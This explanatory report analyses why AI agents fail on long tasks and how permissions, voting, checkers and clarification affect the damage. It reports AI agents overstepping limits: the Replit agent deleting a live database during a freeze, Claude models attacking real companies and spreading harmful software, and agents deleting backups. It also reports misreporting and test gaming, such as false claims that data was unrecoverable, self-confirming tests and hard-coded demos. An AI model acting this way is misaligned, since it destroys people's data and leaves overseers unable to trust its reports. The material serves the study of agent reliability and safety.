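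Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss on MCP-Atlas, a third on SWE-Bench Pro and about a fifth on TheAgentCompany. Agents differed greatly in how often they asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs on MCP-Atlas, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked on SWE-Bench Pro. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that information about the goal lost most of its value unless it arrived very early in a run.

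### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study a similar division with a tool from statistics. They want to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct answer, and variance is how much its behaviour differs between attempts. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if every error is inconsistent.

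If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and error is the squared distance from 1, then an agent with success rate p on a task has a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). The random agent, with its 70% success rate, has an error of 0.30, of which 0.09 is bias² and 0.21 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 70%. The agent that always misreads the same tasks also has a 70% success rate, but it has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0%.

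In this simple case, error-incoherence on a task equals p, the success rate. An agent that fails at random 90% of the time would have an error-incoherence of only 10%, because failure is its average behaviour. Low incoherence therefore doesn't prove that an agent has a stable wrong goal.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tests included multiple-choice science and general-knowledge questions, and software issues from SWE-bench. They scored each SWE-bench attempt by which unit tests it passed. Errors were more inconsistent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

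Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at that question's median length. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence, although average success was similar. The comparison can't show that length caused the inconsistency, since an attempt may run long because something has already gone wrong.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance without changing bias, which is why voting reduces inconsistent errors.

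Bias and variance correspond only loosely to misreading and step error. A misreading that recurs in every run adds to bias, and an occasional step error adds mostly to variance. But a misreading that varies between runs also adds to variance, and a step the agent can never complete adds to bias even if the agent understood the request. In the earlier table of four cases, bias and variance correspond to the columns, while misreading and step error correspond to the rows.

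The choice of tasks weakens the match further. Bias can be measured only against a correct answer, so Hägele and colleagues used tasks with well-defined targets, which they believe had no meaningful misspecification of the goal. They worry that where developers specify a training objective poorly, the resulting bias would come to dominate as other errors shrink. A poorly specified training objective is different from a user's vague request, but the arithmetic is the same as when e falls and m does not in the model (1 − m)(1 − e)^n. The finding that long runs fail inconsistently therefore applies mainly to agents with a clear target, and it does not show that misreadings become rare on long tasks.

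### How careful benchmarks hide misreadings

Benchmark tasks are usually hard to misread, so m, the chance of a misreading, is lower on them than in ordinary use. GAIA, for instance, favours questions with short, unambiguous answers.

Suppose, with invented rates, that an agent fails every task it misreads, and that step errors make it fail 20% of the tasks it reads correctly. If it misreads 1% of the requests in a benchmark, it succeeds 79% of the time, and misreadings cause about 5% of its failures. If it misreads 15% of the requests that real users send, it succeeds 68% of the time, and misreadings cause 47% of its failures. An agent can therefore fail for different reasons in use than on a benchmark, even if its skill at each step is the same.

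Selection can lower m again. Pu and colleagues kept original tasks from MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro only if every reference model had solved them at least once, to make sure that later failures came from the missing details. But this filter also removes any task that even one of those models misreads every time. Similarly, a benchmark that discards tasks because no agent can pass them may discard some that the agents could do if they understood the request.

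Poor grading, by contrast, makes misreading look more common than it is. In one OSWorld task, the agent is asked for five addresses but the grading script accepts only three, so a correct reading looks like a misreading. Such tasks also make clarification look more useful than it is. A benchmark can therefore understate misreading in ordinary work while exaggerating it on particular tasks.

Coding sessions in which a user reveals what they want over several messages are closer to ordinary use. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) examined 287 failed runs from such sessions, in which a language model played the user. GPT-5.5 labelled the causes of failure. Misinterpretations and bad assumptions made up about 14% of the labels, while bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third. A run could have several labels, so the 14% is not the share of runs that failed because of a misreading. Another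 12% of the labels were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned. The researchers treat these as likely faults in the benchmark, although real users also leave out requirements.

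## How do freedom of action and broad permissions change the damage?

A success rate counts all failed runs equally, but some failures do far more damage than others. Suppose two agents each have to archive 1,000 customer records. The first has a 1% chance of mishandling each record, independently of the others. The second has a 1% chance of misreading the request and mishandling all 1,000, and otherwise makes no errors. Both mishandle an average of 10 records per run.

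| | 1% chance for each record | 1% chance for all records together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number damaged | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 99 |
| Runs with no damage | 0.004% | 99% |
| Damage in the worst 1% of runs | 18 records or more | 1,000 records |

If the errors on any two records have a correlation of ρ, the number of damaged records has

variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is 1,000 and p is 0.01. In the table, ρ is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. A correlation of only 0.01 is enough to raise the standard deviation from about 3 to 10.

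Testers see the first agent's errors almost at once, but someone who tries the second agent 50 times has a 61% chance of seeing no damage. The consequences can also differ even when the average damage is the same. Staff can repair ten records by hand, but a company that loses all its customer records may not recover.

A step error can also cause the larger kind of loss, such as when an agent types "months" instead of "years" in the query that selects the accounts. The size of the loss depends on how much a single mistake can affect.

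### How detection time and permissions limit the loss

Suppose an agent with the wrong goal changes r records per minute, someone stops it after T minutes, and its permissions let it change at most K records. Then

damage ≤ min(rT, K)

An agent that deletes one record per second would need about 17 minutes to delete all 1,000. If the user notices after five minutes, it has deleted 300. If its permissions cover only 50 records at a time, it can delete at most 50 before a person must approve the next batch. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a misreading and the reviewer always recognises the problem in the first batch. The permission limit then reduces the average loss from 10 records to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 99 to 5.

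Reviewing work in batches helps much less with independent errors than with an early misreading. A reviewer who approves each batch without checking every record will still let through about 10 errors in 1,000 records, because a misfiled record in one batch doesn't help predict errors in the next. Detecting the problem quickly also helps little if the agent can delete everything with a single query, since the damage is complete before anyone can react.

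*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "blast radius" for everything that one mistake or security breach can affect before the agent needs new authorisation. The blast radius depends on what the agent's credentials, tools and network connections allow, so a warning in the prompt does not reduce it. Permission to delete backups is especially dangerous because it can make a repairable loss permanent.

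### Freedom of action

Freedom of action is how many choices an agent may make without asking, and breadth of permissions is how many systems and records it can read, change or delete. One agent might have full control of a company's servers but need approval for every command, while another might work unsupervised all night with access to only one folder.

More freedom gives an agent more decisions, and so more chances for a step error, just as a longer task does. It also lets an agent with a wrong goal continue past obstacles that would otherwise have stopped it. Suppose a user wants inactive accounts archived, but the agent misreads the request and starts deleting them, and the database blocks the deletion of accounts with unpaid invoices. An agent that has to report obstacles would tell the user, who would then learn of the mistake. An agent that may solve the problem itself could delete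 the invoices and carry on.

But an agent that is free to explore may also discover that it has misread its task. If it can look through past orders, it might notice that many "inactive" customers order every other year and reconsider what the user meant. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a report on a year of agent deployments inside one organisation, in which overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. Permission to read more records may help the agent understand its task, although it exposes more private data, whereas permission to change more records increases the damage if the agent has misunderstood.

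### Optimising a goal that leaves something out

Pursuing a slightly wrong goal further can turn a benefit into a loss. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person who cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so raising some attributes eventually means lowering others. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only J of the L attributes, and the robot pursues that goal as far as it can.

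They prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its goal is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of those attributes further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, so it would not have settled.

The main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the last two at 7, for a total of 16, and the goal mentions only revenue and engagement. As the system moves resources towards those two, the total can rise to 20, when all four equal 5. If it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the total is about 14, which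 leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

A second theorem gives conditions under which pursuing any fixed, incomplete goal eventually pushes the person's utility below any level, however low. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or bad, and at least one attribute the goal omits must be able to fall far enough.

In this model, narrower permissions would correspond to a higher minimum for the attributes the goal omits, and less freedom of action would correspond to stopping the robot sooner. For example, suppose an agent's goal is to make the customer database as small as possible, and the goal omits the value of old orders. If the agent cannot delete orders, it cannot drive that value to zero.

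The theorems assume that the robot optimises without end and that nobody changes its goal. Most agents stop when the task seems complete. An agent that archives the wrong 400 accounts has misread a finite task, but it isn't maximising anything. The theorems also don't show how soon the harm arrives. They apply best to open-ended requests, such as "cut storage costs", where an agent can always do more and may not know what else the user values.

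Small errors in a goal can matter a great deal under similar assumptions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small reward for an intermediate stage makes it optimal for an agent to stay there and never pursue the final goal, even though the final goal carries a much larger reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any progress on its goal is then a real gain, but it is hard to protect a large and partly unknown set of attributes. The second is for the person to update the goal regularly so that it always names the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world only a little between updates. If the robot may destroy things for negligible gain, the only way to rule out a loss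 is to switch it off at once.

### Harmful actions in successful runs

Rahman and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent sacrificed something its task did not mention. The disk filled up while the agent was building a software project, so it deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run. The project then built correctly, and the agent's attempt counted as solved. The agent had understood the request, so this was a step error, but a test of the finished project could not detect it.

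They found such cases by auditing all their runs, including successful ones, for unsafe actions. A language model identified 65 such actions, none of which the task required. Agents took 97% of them without acknowledging any risk, and 75% were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). Many came late in long runs, when agents were clearing files or freeing resources to continue.

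Between 3 and 14 of the runs scored as solved contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them. This is a small share of the 2,518 runs. But the step-by-step labels had marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct. Those labels measure progress on the task, and a step can advance the task while destroying something else.

The audit can't show how often agents cause this kind of damage in ordinary use. Benchmark environments are disposable, so their designers can give agents permissions that a careful company would not.

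### Experiments on freedom and permissions

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents do more than a harmless request asked for. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two obvious pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old-looking file that is the only backup of the company's passwords. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest, but three of the four agent products tested deleted the backup.

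The full benchmark has 500 scenarios. The next table shows the share of runs in which the agent took at least one action outside the request, for three models that Qu and colleagues ran in all four products. OpenHands asks before continuing, while the other three products are more permissive.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
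| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

So the same model exceeded its task 25 times as often in one product as in another. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks than the others, about 75%, although its results leave out runs that timed out. Less freedom of action probably explains part of the difference, but the products also differ in other ways, such as their instructions and tools. Qu and colleagues chose scenarios in which cautious and overeager agents would behave differently, so the percentages do not estimate how often agents exceed their tasks in everyday work. The scoring was automatic, and when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those it had flagged were harmless.

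Some of these actions happen because the agent misreads how far a request extends. In 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, Qu and colleagues removed a passage that spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. The share of runs that went too far rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. In the larger benchmark, where other features of the scenarios also varied, the effect was much weaker, at 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6.

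Ordinary phrases can lead to the same misreading. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), an agent asked to leave "only the finished document" visible treated the source files as clutter and deleted them. Another user asked for uninterrupted access to a folder, and the agent gave everyone permission to change the files in it. These examples come from a deliberate search for wordings that cause harm, so they don't show how often such misreadings happen.

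Agents also use broad permissions when they don't need them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models simulated tasks with six tools each, three with narrow privileges and three with broad ones. Any of the six could do the job. For example, an agent could answer a question about a calendar with a tool that reads only the calendar, or with one that also opens emails and files. Six models used a broad tool in more than 30% of the 544 scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

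Agents were more likely to choose a broad tool after narrow ones failed. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary faults unrelated to privileges, such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Convenience may also matter. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark of tool choice, reports that models prefer tools that need fewer inputs, and that they choose a tool covering many resources when they could use a narrower one several times.

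None of these experiments compares the damage the same agent does on the same task under narrower and broader permissions. Yang and colleagues kept all six tools available and recorded which ones the models chose, while Qu and colleagues compared whole products. Research on unrequested actions is also very new. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a July survey, lists only one paper that measures them, the one by Qu and colleagues. So the claim that broader permissions increase the damage rests mostly on the arithmetic and on incidents.

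### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day the agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, Lemkin's community for software businesses. The database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,190 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters.

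The best explanation is that the agent disregarded an instruction. The freeze left little room for misreading, since any deletion would violate it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent later attributed the deletion to panic over empty query results and admitted running commands without authorisation. This account is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible story after the fact. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

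A false assumption by Lemkin made the error much more damaging. He thought the development database was separate from the live one, but they were the same. The agent therefore had permission to delete live records throughout the project, and the freeze was only a written instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced that the company would separate the two databases. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database, so the same command would now destroy test data instead.

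### Claude models on the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises, which required a model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. In each prompt, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model was also not told which systems it was allowed to attack.

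Claude Opus 4.7 misread which target an exercise meant. It found a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, recognised that the company was real, and assumed that it was part of the exercise. It then downloaded user data and deleted records. Four separate runs attacked the same company, as one would expect from a common cause. When Anthropic replayed parts of a run with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

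The false premise explains the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5 much less well. That model uploaded harmful software to a public package repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic replayed the run with the evidence edited to make this clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Disregard of evidence therefore explains its behaviour better than an honest misunderstanding does.

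Anthropic initially took the models' statements more at face value. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered the three incidents known at the time, which the company then considered closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. An agent's own account of its task can be part of the failure, which makes it harder to tell a misreading from a rationalisation.

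In a third incident, an internal research model spent much of its time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It first concluded that it was in a complete replica and broke into outside accounts. Its exploration eventually exposed the mistake, and it stopped immediately. But when Anthropic replayed the run from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so its discovery may have been lucky.

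Unintended internet access made all four attacks possible, and Anthropic believes none would have occurred if the exercises had been isolated as planned. Slow detection gave the models more time. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic did not discover the fourth incident, from January, until August. Such cases appear to be rare, since a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

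This kind of behaviour can also occur without misconfigured access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model also took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

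## When do retries, voting and step-by-step checks help?

Repeating a step can make an unreliable agent much more reliable if its errors are independent. Suppose three agents carry out the same step, each with a 1% chance of error, and the harness takes the majority answer. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three agents do, which has probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. A single agent would complete 100 such steps without an error in 37% of runs, while three agents voting on every step would do so in 97%. With five voters, the chance of a wrong decision falls to about one in 100,000.

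If there is also a 1% chance that all the agents misread the request in the same way, a vote of three is wrong about 1.03% of the time and a vote of five about 1.001%. Adding more agents brings the figure closer to 1% but never below it. Independent errors also tend to produce different wrong answers, and *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that the right answer can then win without a majority. Agents that share a misreading will usually agree on the same wrong answer.

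The earlier two-cause model assumed a 10% chance of misreading the task and a 0.1% chance of error at each step. In that model, a majority vote of three on every step raises success on 1,000-step tasks from 33% to just under 90%. Misreadings cause 97% of the remaining failures.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers face the same problem with backup equipment, since a second pump is no help if one flood disables both. Their beta-factor model divides each part's failures in two. A fraction β has a common cause that disables every part at once, and the remaining 1 − β happen independently. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* gives vibration, temperature and improper maintenance as typical common causes. If each part fails with probability p, a majority vote of three fails with a probability of roughly

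βp + 3[(1 − β)p]²

Adding parts shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. With p = 1% and β = 10%, the vote fails 0.12% of the time, four times as often as it would if all failures were independent. With β = 50%, it fails 0.51% of the time, so three agents fail only about half as often as one.

Nobody has a standard value of β for language models, but there is good evidence that they fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared the answers of 67 models from 21 providers to 330 mathematics problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2%. No vote could therefore score above 94.8% on this set, and neither could a system that picks one model to answer each problem. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3% of problems, so low correlations between pairs can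 give false comfort. (A faulty answer key would also make every model look wrong, so some of the 17 may not be real failures.)

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied the beta-factor model to a vote of three models. The models read pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for nine substances, ten times each. GPT-5-mini made no errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 runs, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30. The vote corrected 36 of these 37 failures, but it did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini alone. The researchers tried different common-cause fractions but did not measure the real one.

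The voting rule can also fail, which limits how low the error rate can go. In the one vote that went wrong, a server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the other two models had to agree, but one had left out a hazard statement. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the voting rule failed 5% of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

### A million steps without an error

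The most striking success of voting comes from MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The player must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

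MAKER used a separate call to a fairly small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The model received the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and the harness passed both to the next call. Because each call started afresh, the model never had to read a long history that might contain errors. Such histories made models less accurate in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues.

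At each move, the harness collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers are identical. The correct answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong decision on each move, so a task of a million moves would succeed only 34% of the time. A lead of four would raise the success rate to 99%. GPT-4.1 mini had an error rate below 1%, and Meyerson and colleagues calculated that a lead of three would be enough for it.

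In this example, raising the required lead by one vote divides the chance of a wrong decision by about 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s. The calculation depends on splitting the task into small steps. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, two calls would hardly ever agree on a correct sequence, and the expected cost would be more than 10,000 times as high.

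Some errors were correlated even here. When a response ran beyond about 700 tokens (pieces of words), the model was often repeating itself without making progress, and its error rate rose to around 10%. The harness discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format and requested another. Without this rule, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

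MAKER had advantages that many agents lack. Its goal was unambiguous, and its prompt supplied a known strategy, so the models only had to carry out a plan. Every move had a single right answer in a fixed format, so the harness could count votes by exact match and the researchers could measure error rates on sample moves before the full run.

Voting on each move of the puzzle may not correct a wrong goal. The usual strategy for an even number of disks always moves the smallest disk round the pegs in the same direction. With 19 disks, the same rule builds the whole tower on the middle peg. Every move would be legal and every vote could be unanimous, but the tower would end up in the wrong place. Similarly, voting on each of the 400 customer accounts would catch nearly every misfiled record, but only if someone had first told the voters what "old" and "remove" meant.

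### When the checker makes mistakes

Checking can be cheaper than voting. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, show that if a perfect checker examines every step and the agent retries until it passes, a task of n steps costs on average

n(1 + c) / (1 − e)

where c is the price of a check relative to a call to the model, and e is the chance of an error. With e = 1% and a check as expensive as a call, each step costs about two calls, compared with at least three for MAKER's vote, and no errors remain.

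Real checkers miss errors and also raise false alarms. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for the effect of both. If a step is correct with probability p before the check, it is correct afterwards with probability

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

The catch rate c is the share of errors that the checker flags, and the fix rate r is the share of flagged errors that the agent repairs. The false-alarm rate f is the share of correct steps that the checker flags by mistake, and the breakage rate b is the share of those that the agent spoils. If p is the share of steps that are correct before checking, then checking helps only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb, meaning that the agent repairs more steps than it spoils.

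Suppose p is 99%, the checker catches 80% of errors, and the agent repairs 75% of those but breaks 25% of the correct steps it tries to fix.

| | Success on one step | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 99.0% | 37% |
| No false alarms | 99.6% | 67% |
| 2% false alarms | 99.1% | 41% |
| 4% false alarms | 98.6% | 25% |

False alarms matter this much because there are 99 correct steps for every wrong one. An agent does worse with a checker that flags only 4% of the correct steps than with no checker.

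Dastidar measured these rates in a commercial agent made by Leni, the company Dastidar runs. After the agent edited a spreadsheet, a separate program recalculated it and a small model compared the results with the user's instructions. Over 397 tasks, this checker flagged eight spreadsheets. All eight had errors, and the agent fixed six of them. The checker missed another 32 spreadsheets with errors. The catch rate was 20%, the fix rate 75% and the false-alarm rate zero. The check alone raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points, to 91.25%. Since these rates are for whole tasks, they may not apply to single steps.

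Dastidar saw no false alarms and so could not measure the breakage rate, but a coding experiment gives an estimate. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the last. When two of the agents were told that correct work had failed, about 98% of their changes left it working. With a breakage rate of 2% instead of 25%, the last row of the table would show 62% success on 100 steps. False alarms may therefore do little harm in coding, although they still take time.

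Retries can't make up for a checker that accepts wrong answers. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that keeps the first result to pass a check. In its example, the checker rejects half of all attempts, and one in 5,000 of the results it accepts is wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the agent needs fewer than 200 attempts on average for 100 steps and gets them all right at least 95.6% of the time. Unlimited attempts would raise that minimum only to 98%, because extra retries keep the agent from running out of attempts but don't make an accepted result more likely to be right.

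### How often to save

An agent loses less work after a failure if it can return to a recent saved state, but saving too often wastes effort. In 1974 J. W. Young worked out the best interval between saves for computers, and *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified derivation.

Suppose each save costs as much as C steps, the agent saves every T steps, and failures come M steps apart on average. Saving adds C/T to the cost of each step. With a constant hazard rate, a failure is about equally likely anywhere between two saves, so it wastes T/2 steps on average. Spread over the whole run, that is T/(2M) per step. The total, C/T + T/(2M), is smallest when its two parts are equal, which gives Young's approximation:

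T = √(2CM)

If a save takes one step and a failure happens every 1,000 steps, the agent should save about every 45 steps. Saving and repeated work then add about 4.5% to the length of the run. Saving every 10 steps or every 200 steps would add 10.5%.

A constant hazard rate also makes it best to space saves evenly. A stretch of T steps loses T²/(2M) steps on average, so doubling its length quadruples the expected loss. Two stretches of 45 steps lose about two steps in total, whereas stretches of 20 and 70 lose 2.65. If the hazard rate fell during a run, the agent should save more often near the start. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) notes that the formula also assumes the average time between failures is long compared with the time a save takes.

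Young's formula suits crashes, which are obvious at once. Agents' errors are often silent until a check finds them, and the agent then has to redo all the steps since the last check, rather than half of them on average as with a crash. For this case, Zhao and colleagues derive an interval of roughly √(CM), where C is now the work a check takes. This gives about 31 steps in the same example.

They tested their formula with GPT-6 Astra on 16-step chains of arithmetic, where the model made an error at about 5% of steps. Without checks, it completed 51 of 100 chains. On a separate set, a program checked the work every four steps and returned the model to the last correct state after a failure, and the model completed 99 of 100. This used the equivalent of 25.2 calls per chain on average, exactly as they had predicted. But the program could always compute the right answer, which few real tasks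 allow.

Returning to a saved state helps even less when errors are detected late. Saxena and colleagues find that when errors take very long to detect, the interval between saves should be at least as long as that delay. Otherwise the latest saved states may already contain the error. A misreading at the start is an extreme case, because every later saved state contains it.

### When the check shares the misreading

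An agent that misreads its task may also write the wrong tests. In the customer database, a test that no inactive accounts remain would pass even though the agent had deleted the wrong records.

Agents' own tests are poor evidence of success even when the requirements are detailed. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten coding agents build software features in stages, with no feedback between stages. When an agent's own last test passed, the stage also passed the researchers' hidden tests 52.7% of the time, hardly more than the 50.4% for all stages. In 239 of the failed stages, the agent's tests had passed and covered every listed requirement, and no failure in the previous stage could explain the result. About 54% of these failures came from faulty logic or a misread specification. In 34 of the 60 such stages that the researchers examined, the specification explicitly stated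 the first behaviour that the agent got wrong.

More tests of the same kind may not help. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), most failures were programs that passed the agent's own tests but failed the hidden ones. The agent revises both its code and its tests as it works, so the code can pass even when both omit something the user needs. *VerifierBench* (2026) calls a similar habit "confirmatory self-testing". Agents wrote programs to judge other solutions, and some added conditions that the task did not require. Those agents then tested their programs only on solutions that met the extra conditions, so the tests could not expose the mistake.

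A second agent can't notice the first agent's misreading if it sees only the first agent's summary of the task. It needs the user's original request, and even then it may read "old" in the same way.

Retries from the same request can help only with misreadings that vary between runs. Even then, the agent has no reason to prefer the correct attempt unless it has outside information.

### Different models and outside verdicts

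Using different models can weaken the common cause. In Chen's data, on a mix of benchmarks, errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same family (0.53) than between models from different families (0.46). At matched quality, a varied group of models also did better than a group whose errors were highly correlated. If three models each had an independent 10% chance of misreading a request, a majority would misread it only 2.8% of the time.

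Voting selects the most common reading of a request, which may not be the one the user meant. If three models each have a 60% chance of wrongly taking "old" to mean inactive, a majority will do so 65% of the time, even if their errors are independent. Voting then makes the misreading more likely. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest passing the question to a human reviewer when the models disagree, but they did not test this.

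Evidence on whether a separate reviewer helps is mixed. In Dastidar's spreadsheet system, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two when the model that had written the spreadsheet also checked it. This comparison rests on single runs, and the usual checker was specially trained as well as independent. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished code, including code by other models, and on average the models judged it correctly only 53% of the time. Seven of the ten accepted at least 77% of the wrong programs, while the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The errors in that code were mostly broken features and missing requirements, so the result doesn't show how well models would spot a misread request.

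Telling agents that they had failed helped more. On their own, Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed an average of 51% of the 20-request chains. When the researchers told them each time a request had failed the hidden tests and allowed one repair, without saying what was wrong, the average rose to 59%. Restarting an agent on the same code without that message did not help, so the improvement came from knowing about the failure rather than from the extra attempt. Some retries on OSWorld similarly worked because the agent learned that its first attempt had failed.

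Telling the models repeatedly that they had failed brought smaller and smaller gains. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their failures after one message and between 54% and 59% after eight, with little improvement after the fourth. A single message naming the failed tests worked about as well as three messages that only reported failure.

An outside check helps only to the extent that it matches what the user wants. In *Building to the Test* (2026), coding agents had to build a software library. Agents with access to the tests passed them by writing the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demonstration, leaving the library unused or missing.

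## What catches a misreading, and how early must it be caught?

An agent that has misread its task needs to learn what the user meant, which it usually can't do by checking its own work. The earlier it learns this, the more of the error it can avoid. If, before the agent deletes anything, the user explains that "old" means closed for more than seven years, the agent can avoid the whole error. After the last deletion, the agent can only use the explanation to work out what to repair.

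### Details that arrive late

Gulati and colleagues measured how much the timing matters. They took 84 incomplete requests from LHAW and supplied the missing detail when the agent was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through its run, in a user message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." For comparison, agents also attempted each task with the full request and with the detail never supplied. The agents could not ask questions, so the 6,048 runs measure how much the information helped, not whether an agent would have noticed that it was missing.

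A simple model of commitment explains why a late answer should be worth less. Let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing fact. Then

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

because the agent can't take back what it has already done. The goal affects almost every action, so information about it should lose value quickly. The location of a data file affects only the steps that use the file, and the agent may find it anyway by looking around, so that information should lose value slowly.

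Taken literally, the formula is too strict. If every action depends on the goal, C equals 1 after a single step, and learning the goal after that would be useless. The model makes more sense if C is the share of the work that the agent can no longer redo. C is then 0 for an agent that has only read files, even if it has the wrong goal.

The table gives pass@3 for the main groups of tasks. Each pair is one model attempting one task.

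| | Pairs | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
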